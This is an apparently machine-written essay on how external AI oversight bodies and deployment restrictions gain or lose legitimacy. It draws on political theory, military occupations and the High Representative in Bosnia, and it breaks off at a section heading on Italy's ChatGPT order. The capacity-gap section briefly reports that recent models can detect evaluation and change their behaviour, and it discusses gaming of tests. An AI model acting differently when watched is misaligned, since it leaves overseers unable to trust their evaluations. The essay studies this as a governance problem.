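# How outside oversight of AI and imposed limits on its deployment gain and lose legitimacy over time

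## What legitimacy, consent and compliance mean when AI is controlled from outside

Much of the control over artificial intelligence comes from outside the companies that build it. A data protection authority can order a chatbot's maker to stop processing personal data. City councils forbid their police to use facial recognition, governments refuse export licences for chips, suppliers write limits on military use into their contracts, and public institutes test models before release. All of them claim some authority over systems that other people own or use, and whether others accept that authority depends partly on how long they have claimed it. Companies may welcome an oversight body in its first month but ignore its letters in its fifth year, when their customers may have moved to a product outside its authority. Or they may have grown so used to the body that they comply without considering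 refusal.

An *external oversight body* is an institution outside the developer or deployer that examines, approves or corrects what they do with an AI system. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or police force, uses it. A *deployment restriction* is a limit on who may use an AI system, where, or for what, set by someone other than the party it binds. For example, a data regulator that forces a chatbot offline is an external oversight body imposing a deployment restriction.

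### Five things that come apart

An authority has *normative legitimacy* if it has a justified claim to make rules and to expect obedience. It has *perceived legitimacy* if the people subject to it believe it has such a claim. *Consent* is their acceptance of the authority, which they may give expressly or show by continuing to cooperate. *Compliance* is doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. *Effectiveness* is whether the rule achieves its purpose.

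People often run these ideas together in everyday talk. Suppose a city passes a law requiring employers to hire an outside auditor to check their recruitment software for bias and to publish the result. The law has a good claim to normative legitimacy because voters elected the council and the council had the legal power to pass it. Its perceived legitimacy varies, since employers think the city has no right to inspect their software while job applicants welcome the checks. The employers' association has consented out of self-interest, signing an agreement to cooperate in exchange for a later start date. Every employer complies by publishing an audit. But the software still rejects qualified older applicants at the same rate as before, because the law requires checks only for bias by sex and race. Judging the law by the number of published audits would therefore overstate its success.

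A company can comply fully with a rule on paper without the rule having any effect. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. The cars passed the test without meeting its purpose.

Five groups are subject to outside authority over AI, and they respond differently when they stop accepting it. Developers can refuse to sign an agreement or withhold access to a model. Deployers can buy from someone else. Users can disguise which country they are in. Other states can retaliate or build their own technology. The public can vote, sue or obstruct. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, mention the activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the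 bonnets of driverless cars. They also point out that for a general-purpose model nobody can settle in advance who counts as "the public", since new uses keep affecting new people. Consent from one group is therefore weak evidence of consent from another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Meta refused, but what Europeans thought of the code can't be inferred from those decisions.

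### Where legitimacy comes from

Max Weber, from whom most of social science took the concept of legitimacy, held that a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) considers this a serious mistake, because if legitimacy is only belief, a researcher can record its loss but cannot anticipate it. He proposes instead that power is legitimate to the extent that people's beliefs can *justify* it. In the British electoral system, for example, he argues that voters' beliefs about representation had not changed, but the parliaments elected matched the votes cast less and less. The system's legitimacy had therefore weakened before anybody said so in public.

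This places Beetham between the normative and the perceived sense of legitimacy. He judges a power by the standards of the society it governs, not by that society's opinion of it or by a philosopher's outside standard. But *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites him for the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief in rightful power, which is nearly the view Beetham set out to refute.

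Beetham then separates three levels, each with its own way of failing. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| What legitimacy requires | Beetham's name for its absence | An AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority follows established rules | Illegitimacy | A regulator orders a model withdrawn without the legal power to do so |
| Beliefs that both sides share can justify those rules | Legitimacy deficit | A ban rests on an error rate that the technology no longer has |
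| Those subject to the power show consent by their actions | Delegitimation | Developers walk out of a testing agreement they had signed |

Beetham argues that signing an agreement or taking part in a vote confers legitimacy whatever the motive, because the act binds the person who performs it and the powerful can show it to third parties. A company that signs a safety commitment for good press therefore still gives others grounds to hold it to that commitment. Beetham adds that whose consent counts depends on a society's conventions, and that in most past societies only some of the people subject to a power were qualified to give it. In AI, authorities have mostly sought consent from developers.

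*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval of what the institution does, and cognitive legitimacy on people taking the institution for granted. A developer may value a testing institute because a clean result helps sales, because it thinks testing is right, or because it takes testing before a release for granted. If customers stop asking for test results, only the first reason disappears. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, adopts a distinction from earlier work between challenges to performance and challenges to values. An institute that misses a dangerous capability faces a performance challenge, which better testing may answer. Better testing would not satisfy a critic who thinks the state should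 not vet models at all, because that is a challenge to values.

Scholars of the European Union, which governs people who feel they have little say in it, divide legitimacy differently. Fritz Scharpf separated *input* legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and a government's responsiveness to them, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from results. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open the process in between is. According to Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, scholars often assume that good results can make up for low participation and vice versa, but a good process cannot make up for bad results or low participation, and a bad process casts doubt on both. This is a problem for AI oversight, where expert bodies tend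 to have careful procedures but no electorate, and nobody can yet measure their results.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a standard for institutions above the state. Such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but it must also meet conditions that this consent does not guarantee. It must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and its conduct must roughly match its own stated procedures and goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders to dispute its account of itself. An AI evaluator with no competitor may pass the comparison with alternatives today and fail it in four years, without getting any worse, because somebody has built a better one.

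The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their view of the legitimacy of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought those authorities acted fairly than on whether the outcome had favoured them. Abiri applies this finding to AI, arguing that people accept even an adverse decision more readily when they get an explanation they can follow, have had a hearing and see signs of neutrality. It is uncertain how far this applies to corporations. Tyler's respondents were private individuals, and a company with a legal department and quarterly targets may care much more about the outcome.

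### When belief has to make up the difference

Margaret Levi's account of taxation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) fits companies better. She argues that taxpayers comply *quasi-voluntarily*. They pay because they believe that the ruler will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too, while the state keeps penalties in reserve for those who don't. If taxpayers lose either belief, the state has to rely more on penalties.

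A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much work that is. Suppose that complying with an AI rule costs a firm 2 million dollars a year, that the chance of detection is 10%, and that the fine is 10 million. The expected penalty for ignoring the rule is 10% of 10 million, or 1 million. A firm that cares only about money therefore breaks the rule, saving 2 million at an expected price of 1 million. It complies only if it attaches a value of at least 1 million to complying for other reasons. In symbols, with C for the cost of compliance, p for the chance of detection, F for the fine and B for everything else that speaks for complying, the firm complies when

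B ≥ C − pF.

In Levi's account B is largely belief: that the rule is right, that the authority is honest, that others are doing their share. In practice B also includes customers' expectations and plain habit, which is why compliance on its own is poor evidence of what a firm believes. Here is what happens to the required B when circumstances change, in millions of dollars:

| Circumstances | C | pF | B must be at least |
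| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compliance becomes more expensive | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Twice as many firms, same number of inspections | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rivals stop complying and take 1.5 million of business | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The rule, the fine and the regulator are the same in every row, so an authority can come to need two and a half times the belief in its legitimacy that it started with, even if it does nothing wrong.

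Rivals matter most, because one firm's decision changes the cost of complying for the others. Suppose ten firms are under the rule, and each complies only if it values compliance at 1 million or more. The least committed firm values it at 0.9 million, and the other nine at 1.1 million, 1.2 million and so on up to 1.9 million. Suppose also that each firm that drops out costs every remaining firm 0.15 million in lost business. The firm at 0.9 million drops out, which raises the requirement for the others to 1.15 million. The firm at 1.1 million then drops out, which raises it to 1.3 million, and so on until all ten have gone. If each departure cost the others only 0.05 million, the requirement would rise to 1.05 million after the first departure, and the remaining nine would stay. Two industries that look identical from outside in January could therefore have 0% and 90% compliance by December.

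An authority that people no longer believe is legitimate can try to rely on force instead. In this example, penalties alone would secure compliance only if the fine were 20 million or detections doubled. Beetham likewise writes that power can survive the loss of legitimacy, but that coercion then has to be far more extensive. Effort that goes into keeping order, he adds, is no longer available for anything else, as when a teacher spends the lesson on discipline. Because such a power depends on force alone, it can collapse very quickly once people doubt its willingness to use it.

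### What weakens an authority over time

San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition, among the oldest AI restrictions, dates from 2019, and most others began in 2022 or later. A few years is long enough to observe open refusal, which can start within days, but it is a short time for judging slower processes, such as an overseer gradually coming to side with the companies it oversees.

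One way a rule can slowly lose legitimacy is through the *fading of a reason*, which Beetham says can happen by two routes. Beliefs may change, as when people stopped thinking that noble birth made a person fit to rule, or circumstances may change while beliefs stay the same. A council that bans a technology because it makes too many mistakes loses that reason when the mistakes become rare, even if residents are no more tolerant of mistakes than before. The council may have other reasons, such as a dislike of surveillance, but it will now have to argue for them.

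*Growth beyond the original purpose* has a similar effect. In Beetham's scheme, people consent to a particular relation of power, so a developer that agreed to let a government institute test whether its models help with chemical weapons has not agreed to tests for political bias. Deephouse and colleagues note that an organisation's legitimacy often comes up for debate when the organisation tries to extend its domain.

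Those who object may also leave. *Substitution* means replacing the controlled technology or supplier with one outside the controller's reach. It can make compliance a misleading measure of success, because the people still using the controlled product may all follow the rules while the share of activity under control shrinks.

*Dependence on the overseen* arises when an evaluator needs a company's permission to see its model, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. *Capture* occurs when the evaluator comes to serve the company's interests. The risk depends heavily on *publication rights*, meaning the evaluator's freedom to publish its findings without the company's approval. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives to guard against capture, but this helps only if the company cannot choose among them.

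*Uneven enforcement* undermines Levi's second belief, since a firm that sees a rival escape a fine learns that others are not doing their share. Rules that nobody enforces are a special case. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, traces the international declarations on AI from Bletchley in November 2023 through Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and compares them to a currency that is losing value, because each new declaration without enforcement has less influence. A company facing dozens of urgent frameworks cannot tell which of them it must act on and learns to manage them all. Floridi exempts non-binding rules that lead to binding ones, as decades of voluntary data protection frameworks led to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. His argument is conceptual and he does not measure any decline in influence, but he says that evidence that successive declarations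 made binding agreements more likely would refute it.

### The capacity gap

The remaining source of weakness is the *capacity gap*, an overseer's lack of the staff, skill or access it needs to judge what it must. The most capable AI systems may change the nature of this gap.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements, ordered by how far the AI system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. They run from software that estimates the risk of reoffending for American judges, through medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, to Britain's AI Safety Institute and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Rost rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct or halt the system.

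At the low end, the gap is a matter of access. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess the reasoning of COMPAS, the best-known sentencing tool, which predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers do. Trade secrecy prevents that, but a court or legislature could order disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, earns a "strong" for accountability because it still reviews mostly narrow systems whose performance its staff can judge. Rost argues that disclosure stops working at the high end. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and complete training logs does not solve that problem.

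The claim that the kind of opacity changes is more persuasive than the claim that greater capability *causes* weaker governance, which is harder to support from six cases. Rost is the only rater, and says that the sample cannot separate the effects of the systems' abilities from those of the institutions' immaturity. Voluntary commitments are weak because companies made them voluntary. One of the six cases, the nuclear inspection regime of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is an analogy and involves no AI system. The sentencing tools are rated "strained" for legitimacy with hardly any capability gap, so something besides capability must be able to produce the strain. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses, and they should be treated that way for now.

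Gasser and colleagues describe how a gap can widen even when the overseer's staff and skill do not decline. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be measured start working on the measurement, as when schools teach to the test. In AI, test questions have leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed about several standard benchmarks in its report on GPT-4, so a rising score may reflect better ability or mere familiarity with the questions. Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a test, and adaptation comes either from developers training the next version or from a model recognising that it is being tested. But a test still loses value with use, so an overseer who keeps the same test loses capacity every year. They also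 cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found monitoring after release much less developed than testing before it. Overseers therefore have little evidence with which to notice the decline.

### What strengthens it

Giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals is the best-supported remedy, backed by Tyler's research. Abiri accepts that nobody can explain every output of a large model, and suggests instead publishing principles on what the system will and will not do, sending short letters of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and letting people request a review. Cohen and Suzor are warier of consultation run by the powerful, since a company can pick both the participants and the questions. They want people to be able to contest decisions from outside, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers within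 the governance system, and independent sources of information.

However, procedure can provide only limited legitimacy. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri argues that such a board can legitimate how the company moderates speech but cannot justify the company having that power in the first place. Schmidt and Wood make the same point about procedure in the EU.

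Routine strengthens an authority without anyone deciding that it should. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that people have recently examined and found "proper" from those that people simply accept, and consider the accepted ones more secure because nobody is questioning them. An inspection that every developer has always undergone needs no defence. But inspectors can also stop paying attention. They concede in a footnote to their chapter that some reputable organisations may receive only token scrutiny from their regulators. In those cases, routine preserves the regulator's authority while its oversight becomes less effective.

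A *fixed review or end date* addresses this by forcing people to reconsider the question. Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to lapse unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Floridi treats a review or sunset clause as one of four signs that a non-binding rule is making progress, along with a timetable for binding law, duties assigned to named parties, and monitoring. He calls the signs necessary but not sufficient. An end date also has a drawback that neither Gasser and colleagues nor Floridi considers. If compliance requires a large investment up front and the rule may lapse in two years, a firm has reason to delay complying in the hope that it will.

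### Rules that enforce themselves

Until now, the governed could always disobey, but some control over AI removes that option. *Territorial control* is authority over people, firms and things because they are in a place or sell into it, and it works through orders, inspections and penalties. *Technical control* is the power to grant, limit or end use of AI through the technology itself, such as a chip, a user's account or a model that runs on its developer's servers.

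The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the classic account of this power in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. On a computer network the architecture is software, which its owner can rewrite. Drivers can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but not if their car is built so that it cannot exceed the limit. Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, calls this kind of control technological management. His concern is that a rule sets out what people ought to do, or the penalty for disobeying, whereas a technical barrier only determines what they can do. They lose the chance to do the right thing by choice, or to break a bad rule openly and make others think about it.

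The calculation above, which multiplies the chance of detection by the fine, does not apply to a working technical barrier, because the barrier stops users whatever they believe. Other people's beliefs still matter, because somebody at the company must agree to impose the barrier, or a government must be able to compel the company to do so. Territorial authority and technical control often work in sequence. When Italy's data protection authority issued its order against ChatGPT in 2023, it used territorial authority over OpenAI, and OpenAI used technical control over users in Italy.

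Technical control can take effect across borders instantly, but it lasts only as long as the controller holds something the user needs. A developer can close an account but cannot recall a model whose weights the user has already downloaded. Technical control also deprives the controller of a warning. A regulator who sees violations rise learns that a rule is losing support and has time to explain it, amend it or enforce it better. If a technical barrier makes violations impossible, the controller may not notice that users have withdrawn their consent until they have gone elsewhere.

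## Foreign rule over territory, and how control of a technology differs

States governed foreign territory long before anyone controlled AI from outside, and some of these arrangements lasted long enough to show how outside authority changes over time. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) collects the military occupations. Edelstein wrote it a year into the American occupation of Iraq, when commentators often cited Germany and Japan after 1945 as models.

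### Why most occupations fail

Edelstein defines an occupation as the temporary control of a territory by a state that claims no permanent right to it. The intention to leave distinguishes it from annexation and colonial rule. He drew his cases from the wars since 1815 in a standard data set and added occupations that followed no war. He left out short interventions such as Grenada in 1983, wartime conquests such as Germany's conquest of France, and United Nations administrations, which local people often welcome. This left twenty-four cases, plus four he thought too recent to judge: Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

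For each case he compared what the occupier wanted with what it achieved and what it gave up, and asked whether its interests were still secure long after it left. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. Six of the successful occupations began between 1943 and 1945, and the seventh was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon.

Edelstein judges success from the occupier's point of view. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea among the seven successes because North Korea stayed in the communist bloc. His figures therefore measure how effective outside rule was and are only indirect evidence of its legitimacy.

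Edelstein's main argument is that occupations need time to succeed but get harder to sustain the longer they last. Turning an enemy into a stable ally takes years. The occupation of Japan lasted almost seven and began with 450,000 troops. As time passes, the occupied population grows impatient, even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation very expensive, and voters at home want their soldiers back. Edelstein thinks an occupier in trouble has failed whether it stays or leaves. Britain stayed in Egypt until 1954, after declaring nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it would leave. The United States left Cuba in 1902 after four years and had to return in 1906.

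His own dates complicate the claim that success takes a long time. The median success lasted seven years and the median failure twelve, and three of the seven successes took four years or less. This doesn't refute him, since an occupier whose plans are failing often stays because it cannot safely leave. An outside authority's survival is therefore poor evidence that people accept it.

Edelstein names three conditions that buy an occupier time. The table gives the number of successes among the cases in each group.

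| Condition | Present | Partly present | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The population recognises that it needs help | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| Occupier and occupied fear the same outside threat | 6 of 7 | (no such group) | 1 of 17 |
| The occupier's promise to leave is credible | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Japan was in ruins in 1945 and needed help to rebuild. Korea had suffered little damage and had just escaped decades of Japanese rule, so Koreans wanted independence and mostly resented the Americans. Fear of the Soviet Union also did much to make people accept occupation. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany, recalled that Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but met criticism elsewhere in the zone.

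An occupier cannot easily make a credible promise to leave. Edelstein doubts that deadlines help much. An occupier loses little by breaking one, so people tend not to believe it, and if they do, the occupier's opponents wait for the occupation to end. He prefers handing over power in stages in return for cooperation, as the Allies did in southern Italy from 1943.

The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. All seven cases with a shared outside threat date from the end of the Second World War, so the effect of the Soviet threat cannot be separated from the effects of anything else unusual about those years, such as the scale of the defeat or of American spending. Edelstein ran no significance tests because the groups were too small. He made the judgements himself and calls them inherently subjective, though he believes changing a few marginal ones would not alter his conclusions. Others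 judge cases differently. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, counts Egypt as a success because Britain kept its route through the Suez Canal and Egyptians gained some prosperity.

Edelstein also concedes that his conditions are effects of success as well as causes, since people are more likely to feel that they need an occupation that is going well. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards* page, his later book of the same title draws on 26 cases and reaches the same paradox. That is only two more cases than before, so the sample is still small.

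### The High Representative in Bosnia

The Office of the High Representative in Sarajevo resembles AI oversight more closely than any army does, because it is a civilian office that gives orders to other people's institutions and has no troops of its own. It has existed for nearly 31 years, long enough to observe slow changes that no AI case can yet show, although it is a single case in an unusually divided country.

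The High Representative in Bosnia began with very little power. The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, divided the country into Republika Srpska, where Serbs dominate, and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. One of its annexes created the High Representative to monitor the civilian side of the settlement, help the parties carry it out, and interpret the text. *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003) describes a diplomat who was supposed to settle disputes through moral authority while wartime leaders kept refugees from going home.

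In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 states and agencies that supports the Dayton settlement, met in Bonn. According to New Eastern Europe (2025), it "welcomed" the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions, including interim measures when the parties disagreed and action against officials. These "Bonn powers" let him impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. Their legal basis is weak. *Bonn Voyage* (Pepić, 2025) points out that the Dayton agreement never mentions the council, and that the UN Security Council welcomed the Bonn conclusions but did not authorise the powers.

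Successive High Representatives used these powers heavily. Knaus and Martin count 31 decisions in 1998. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database on how parties carry out peace agreements, lists 29 for that year and 90 for 1999 in its *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*. Knaus and Martin give 54 for 2001 and 153 for 2002, and by the end of 2002 the office had dismissed more than a hundred people. On 30 June 2004 alone, High Representative Paddy Ashdown removed 60 elected politicians, according to a Belfer Center commentary.

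The High Representative had issued nearly 900 decisions by January 2010 and almost 1,000 by November 2025, or about 75 a year in the first twelve years and perhaps six a year since. Some later decisions reverse earlier ones. The office's own list includes decisions from August 2014 that lifted bans imposed on politicians in 2001.

#### The charge of empire

Knaus and Martin ran the European Stability Initiative, a think tank with offices in Berlin and Sarajevo. They compared the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia to British rule in India. They accepted emergency powers in principle and agreed that the early mission needed some coercion, as when peacekeepers seized Bosnian Serb television transmitters in 1997 to stop incitement to violence.

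They attacked the way the emergency kept changing. The obstacle was first armed men, then nationalist parties, and, once those parties had lost power, corruption and inefficient tax collection. The day after non-nationalist parties won an election in November 2000, the office imposed ten laws, on subjects from the courts to weights and measures. When a review of judges based on citizens' complaints led to only six dismissals, the office made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply. No independent body could hear appeals. The High Representative answered to the Peace Implementation Council, which his office chaired and whose report it normally drafted.

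They also report that some parties in Bosnia's new coalition would enter government only if the High Representative took over the most controversial economic and social policies. Edelstein describes something similar in Cuba, where the United States had reserved a right to intervene in case of unrest. After losing the 1905 elections, the Liberals stirred up unrest to bring the Americans back. In both countries local politicians used outside authority without necessarily accepting it, so their cooperation is hard to read as consent.

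Knaus and Martin base their remedy on the Roman dictator, whom the republic appointed for a stated emergency and for at most six months. They propose that anyone with exceptional powers should face a limit that outsiders can verify, and that somebody else should enforce it.

Braithwaite, the office's head of communications, called the comparison with India "preposterous" in *Letter to the Guardian* and recalled that many Bosnians had pleaded for international intervention during the war. Perry (2003) argued in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj* that the lack of protest against imposed laws and dismissals suggested that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with them. Bieber (2003), in *Far From Raj*, wanted the High Representative to start and support reform within Bosnia's own institutions. Transitions Online complained in *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* that Bosnians were conspicuously absent from the argument.

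Perry's inference is weak, because people who can lose their jobs without appeal may keep quiet whether or not they agree. Knaus and Martin report that after the office suspended ten judges and two other officials on one day in May 2002, hardly anyone in the judiciary dared to object to the plan to make them all reapply for their jobs.

The fullest defence came later, in *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010), which the lawyer Bart Szewczyk wrote for the European Union's Institute for Security Studies. He reviewed the office's decisions and judged the use of the powers "generally legitimate", though he criticised some decisions. He also argued that political deadlock had grown worse since 2006, when the EU began planning to close the office and rely on the attraction of membership. Szewczyk wanted to keep the powers for preserving peace, democracy and human rights, with a formal hearing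 before each decision. The critics disagreed with him about whether the powers should survive but wanted much the same procedural safeguards.

Local courts eventually provided some review. Ashdown imposed new electoral rules on the city of Mostar in 2004, and Bosnia's Constitutional Court declared them unconstitutional in 2010. According to Pepić, the city went twelve years without municipal elections as a result.

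#### Dodik's defiance and the office today

Leaders in Republika Srpska were already openly defying the office in 2009, when, as Szewczyk notes, they also began legal proceedings against every High Representative who had used the Bonn powers. Their legal case improved in August 2021, when Christian Schmidt took up the post. Pepić calls him the only High Representative whom the Security Council never confirmed in any form. Milorad Dodik, then a leading Bosnian Serb politician and later president of Republika Srpska, called Schmidt "illegitimate" and refused to carry out his decisions. In Beetham's terms, this was a first-level challenge, about whether the authority followed its own rules.

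In 2023 Schmidt imposed changes to the criminal code. A court convicted Dodik of failing to implement the High Representative's decisions, and in 2025 Bosnia's Central Election Commission revoked his mandate as president (European Western Balkans, *What's the future of OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina after Schmidt leaves?*, 2026). The High Representative's office, which has no police, removed its strongest opponent because Bosnian institutions were willing to act. EU peacekeepers sent reinforcements. In his report to the Security Council, reprinted in Kliker.info's *Christian Schmidt uputio Izvještaj Vijeću sigurnosti* (2025), Schmidt judged that fears of a clash between police forces soon passed.

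The conviction ended Dodik's presidency. According to Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN* (2026), a summary of the Office of the High Representative's October 2026 report, he is still a central political figure despite a ban on holding office, and Republika Srpska's assembly has called for the Office to close.

By then the office had also lost some of its support abroad. The Trump administration had lifted American sanctions on Dodik, while Britain kept its own, according to *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation* (Aydogan, 2026). Schmidt announced in May 2026 that he would step down and called it a personal decision, but *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина* (24 Chasa) attributes his departure to American pressure. *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH* (Karadza, 2026) reports the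 office's statement that no court had annulled any of his decisions and that Bosnia had not yet carried out the reforms that would allow the office to close.

Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, has been acting High Representative in Bosnia since the summer. According to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*, he intends to exercise the full mandate until the governments behind the office agree on a successor. Most Security Council members still support the office, but Russia and China want its responsibilities handed to Bosnian leaders immediately. The office has a budget of close to 6 million euros and is short about 700,000 because some states have not paid.

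According to RTV Slon's *OHR upozorava* (2026), the latest report describes fewer direct challenges to the constitution than in early 2025 but continued obstruction by Republika Srpska's authorities, who also ignore Constitutional Court rulings. The office has an obvious interest in finding that Bosnia still needs it, and Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency until this autumn, called the report manipulative.

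The High Representative's legitimacy has therefore not simply declined over thirty-one years. Peace has held, which was the first purpose. Self-government has not developed as the founders hoped, and *The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022) concludes that the country is at best a "controlled democracy". Pepić thinks the powers now rest largely on habit. No one can know how Bosnia would have developed without the office, so critics can blame it for the country's weak institutions while defenders cite the same weakness as the reason to keep it.

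### Territory and technology compared

Knaus and Martin compared international rule in Bosnia with British rule in India, and Edelstein compared military occupations. The territory column in the table below draws partly on their evidence. Neither study covers AI, so the technology column is inferred from how accounts, hosted models and chips work, and the AI cases may prove it wrong.

| Feature | Territorial control | Technical control |
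| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence on the ground | Needs troops, inspectors or willing local officials | Needs nobody where the user is |
| Cost of enforcement | Rises with resistance | Mostly fixed, plus lost sales |
| Speed | Days to issue an order, often years to enforce it | Minutes for an account, years for chips already sold |
| Precision | Can weigh the facts of one case | Exact about accounts, poor at judging purposes |
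| Visibility | Usually public, with named targets | Often only the blocked user notices |
| Room to disobey | Wide, at a price | Narrow while the barrier works |
| Appeal | To local courts, if they have jurisdiction | To the supplier, or to a court that can compel it |
| Exit | Emigrate, secede or outlast the ruler | Change supplier or run a model locally |
| Who bears mistakes | Residents | Blocked users and those who depend on them |

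Cost is another reason technical control gives little warning of lost consent. An occupier who loses consent needs more soldiers, which soon shows up in the budget and in the news at home, but a supplier that blocks accounts pays roughly the same for its filter whether its users approve or are furious.

A supplier can cut off one account among millions without affecting the others, but this precision is less useful than it may seem because the supplier usually has to guess what the account holder is doing. Someone defending a hospital's network and someone attacking it may ask for the same analysis of a piece of malware. Better information does not guarantee a sound decision either. In 1999 the High Representative dismissed Mile Marceta, the elected mayor of the town of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Extremists had beaten him and were still threatening him, and the official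 reason for his dismissal was that this prevented him from doing his job from day to day.

Mistakes under either kind of control mostly harm people who had no part in the decision, and their chance of redress depends on which country's courts have jurisdiction over the controller. Mostar's voters waited years, but a court in their own country eventually ruled. A hospital whose foreign supplier wrongly closes its account may have no court at home that can rule on its case. If the supplier acted on its own government's orders, it may not be free to restore access even if it agrees that closing the account was a mistake.

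Exit is probably where the two differ most. A Bosnian mayor cannot hire a different High Representative, whereas a firm can often buy a different AI model. Whether it does so depends partly on how long it expects a restriction to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction costs a firm 50,000 dollars a year and that switching to another supplier would cost 200,000 dollars once. If the restriction will end within four years, the firm should stay, and if it will last longer, the firm should switch. With v for the yearly loss, T for the number of years the firm expects the restriction to last, and S for the cost of switching, it switches when

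v × T > S.

Competition lowers the cost of switching, S. If a better rival product brings S down to 100,000 dollars, the firm leaves once it expects the restriction to last more than two years. Lifting the restriction afterwards may not bring the firm back, because it would have to pay again to return.

This partly reverses Edelstein's advice about deadlines. In an occupation, a credible deadline encourages armed opponents to wait and prepare. NATO's first force in Bosnia was supposed to leave after twelve months, and Edelstein quotes an observer who thought the deadline helped former enemies get ready for the next fight. A customer waiting for an AI restriction to expire has not yet paid for a replacement, so a credible end date can help the controller keep its customers. It would not help against a user who needs only one forbidden use and can wait for it.

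### Four predictions

*Control of a technology needs less daily consent than control of territory, but it drives more people to look for substitutes.* If this is right, American controls on AI chips should lead buyers to try increasingly hard to do without American chips, while a city that bans its police from using facial recognition should see more quiet rule-breaking. The prediction fails if users stay with a restricted product for years when they could get a comparable one that the controller can't restrict.

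*Restrictions that people expect to last cause more substitution than equally severe ones that they expect to end soon.* Comparing the June 2026 order that took the model Claude Fable 5 offline with the longer chip controls gives only a rough test, because the two differ in so many other ways. A better test is whether customers start switching when they hear that a restriction will continue, or only when it starts to hurt them.

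*Open-ended powers grow unless somebody else enforces their limits.* The case of Bosnia strongly suggests this, and Knaus and Martin expected it of any institution, however well-intentioned. Comparing what an AI overseer demands after several years with the purpose its founders stated would test the prediction for AI. Growth alone would not confirm it, since the technology also changes. Stronger evidence would come from overseers that expand after their original problem has shrunk.

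*Outside authority often weakens first among its backers.* In the occupations Edelstein studied, the occupying powers lost patience at home. In Bosnia, the office removed Dodik from the presidency but then faced a change of policy in Washington. An AI overseer that depends on a government's budget or a supplier's goodwill may therefore be at risk while the companies it oversees are still cooperating. If developers stopped cooperating while the overseer's funding and political support were secure, that would count against this prediction.

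## Orders by national data regulators: ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview AI in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority in the European Union can give orders to a company with no office there if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Italy's data protection authority has given such orders to two American companies, OpenAI and Clearview AI. OpenAI runs ChatGPT. Clearview sells police forces software that matches a photograph of a face against billions of images collected from the web. OpenAI changed its product within a month, while Clearview continued to collect images of faces.

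European authorities have issued decisions against Clearview since 2021, and Italy's regulator issued its ChatGPT order in March 2023. Enough time has passed to see whether authorities have collected the fines and whether courts have upheld them, but not to see whether other companies have begun to take the authorities less seriously.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

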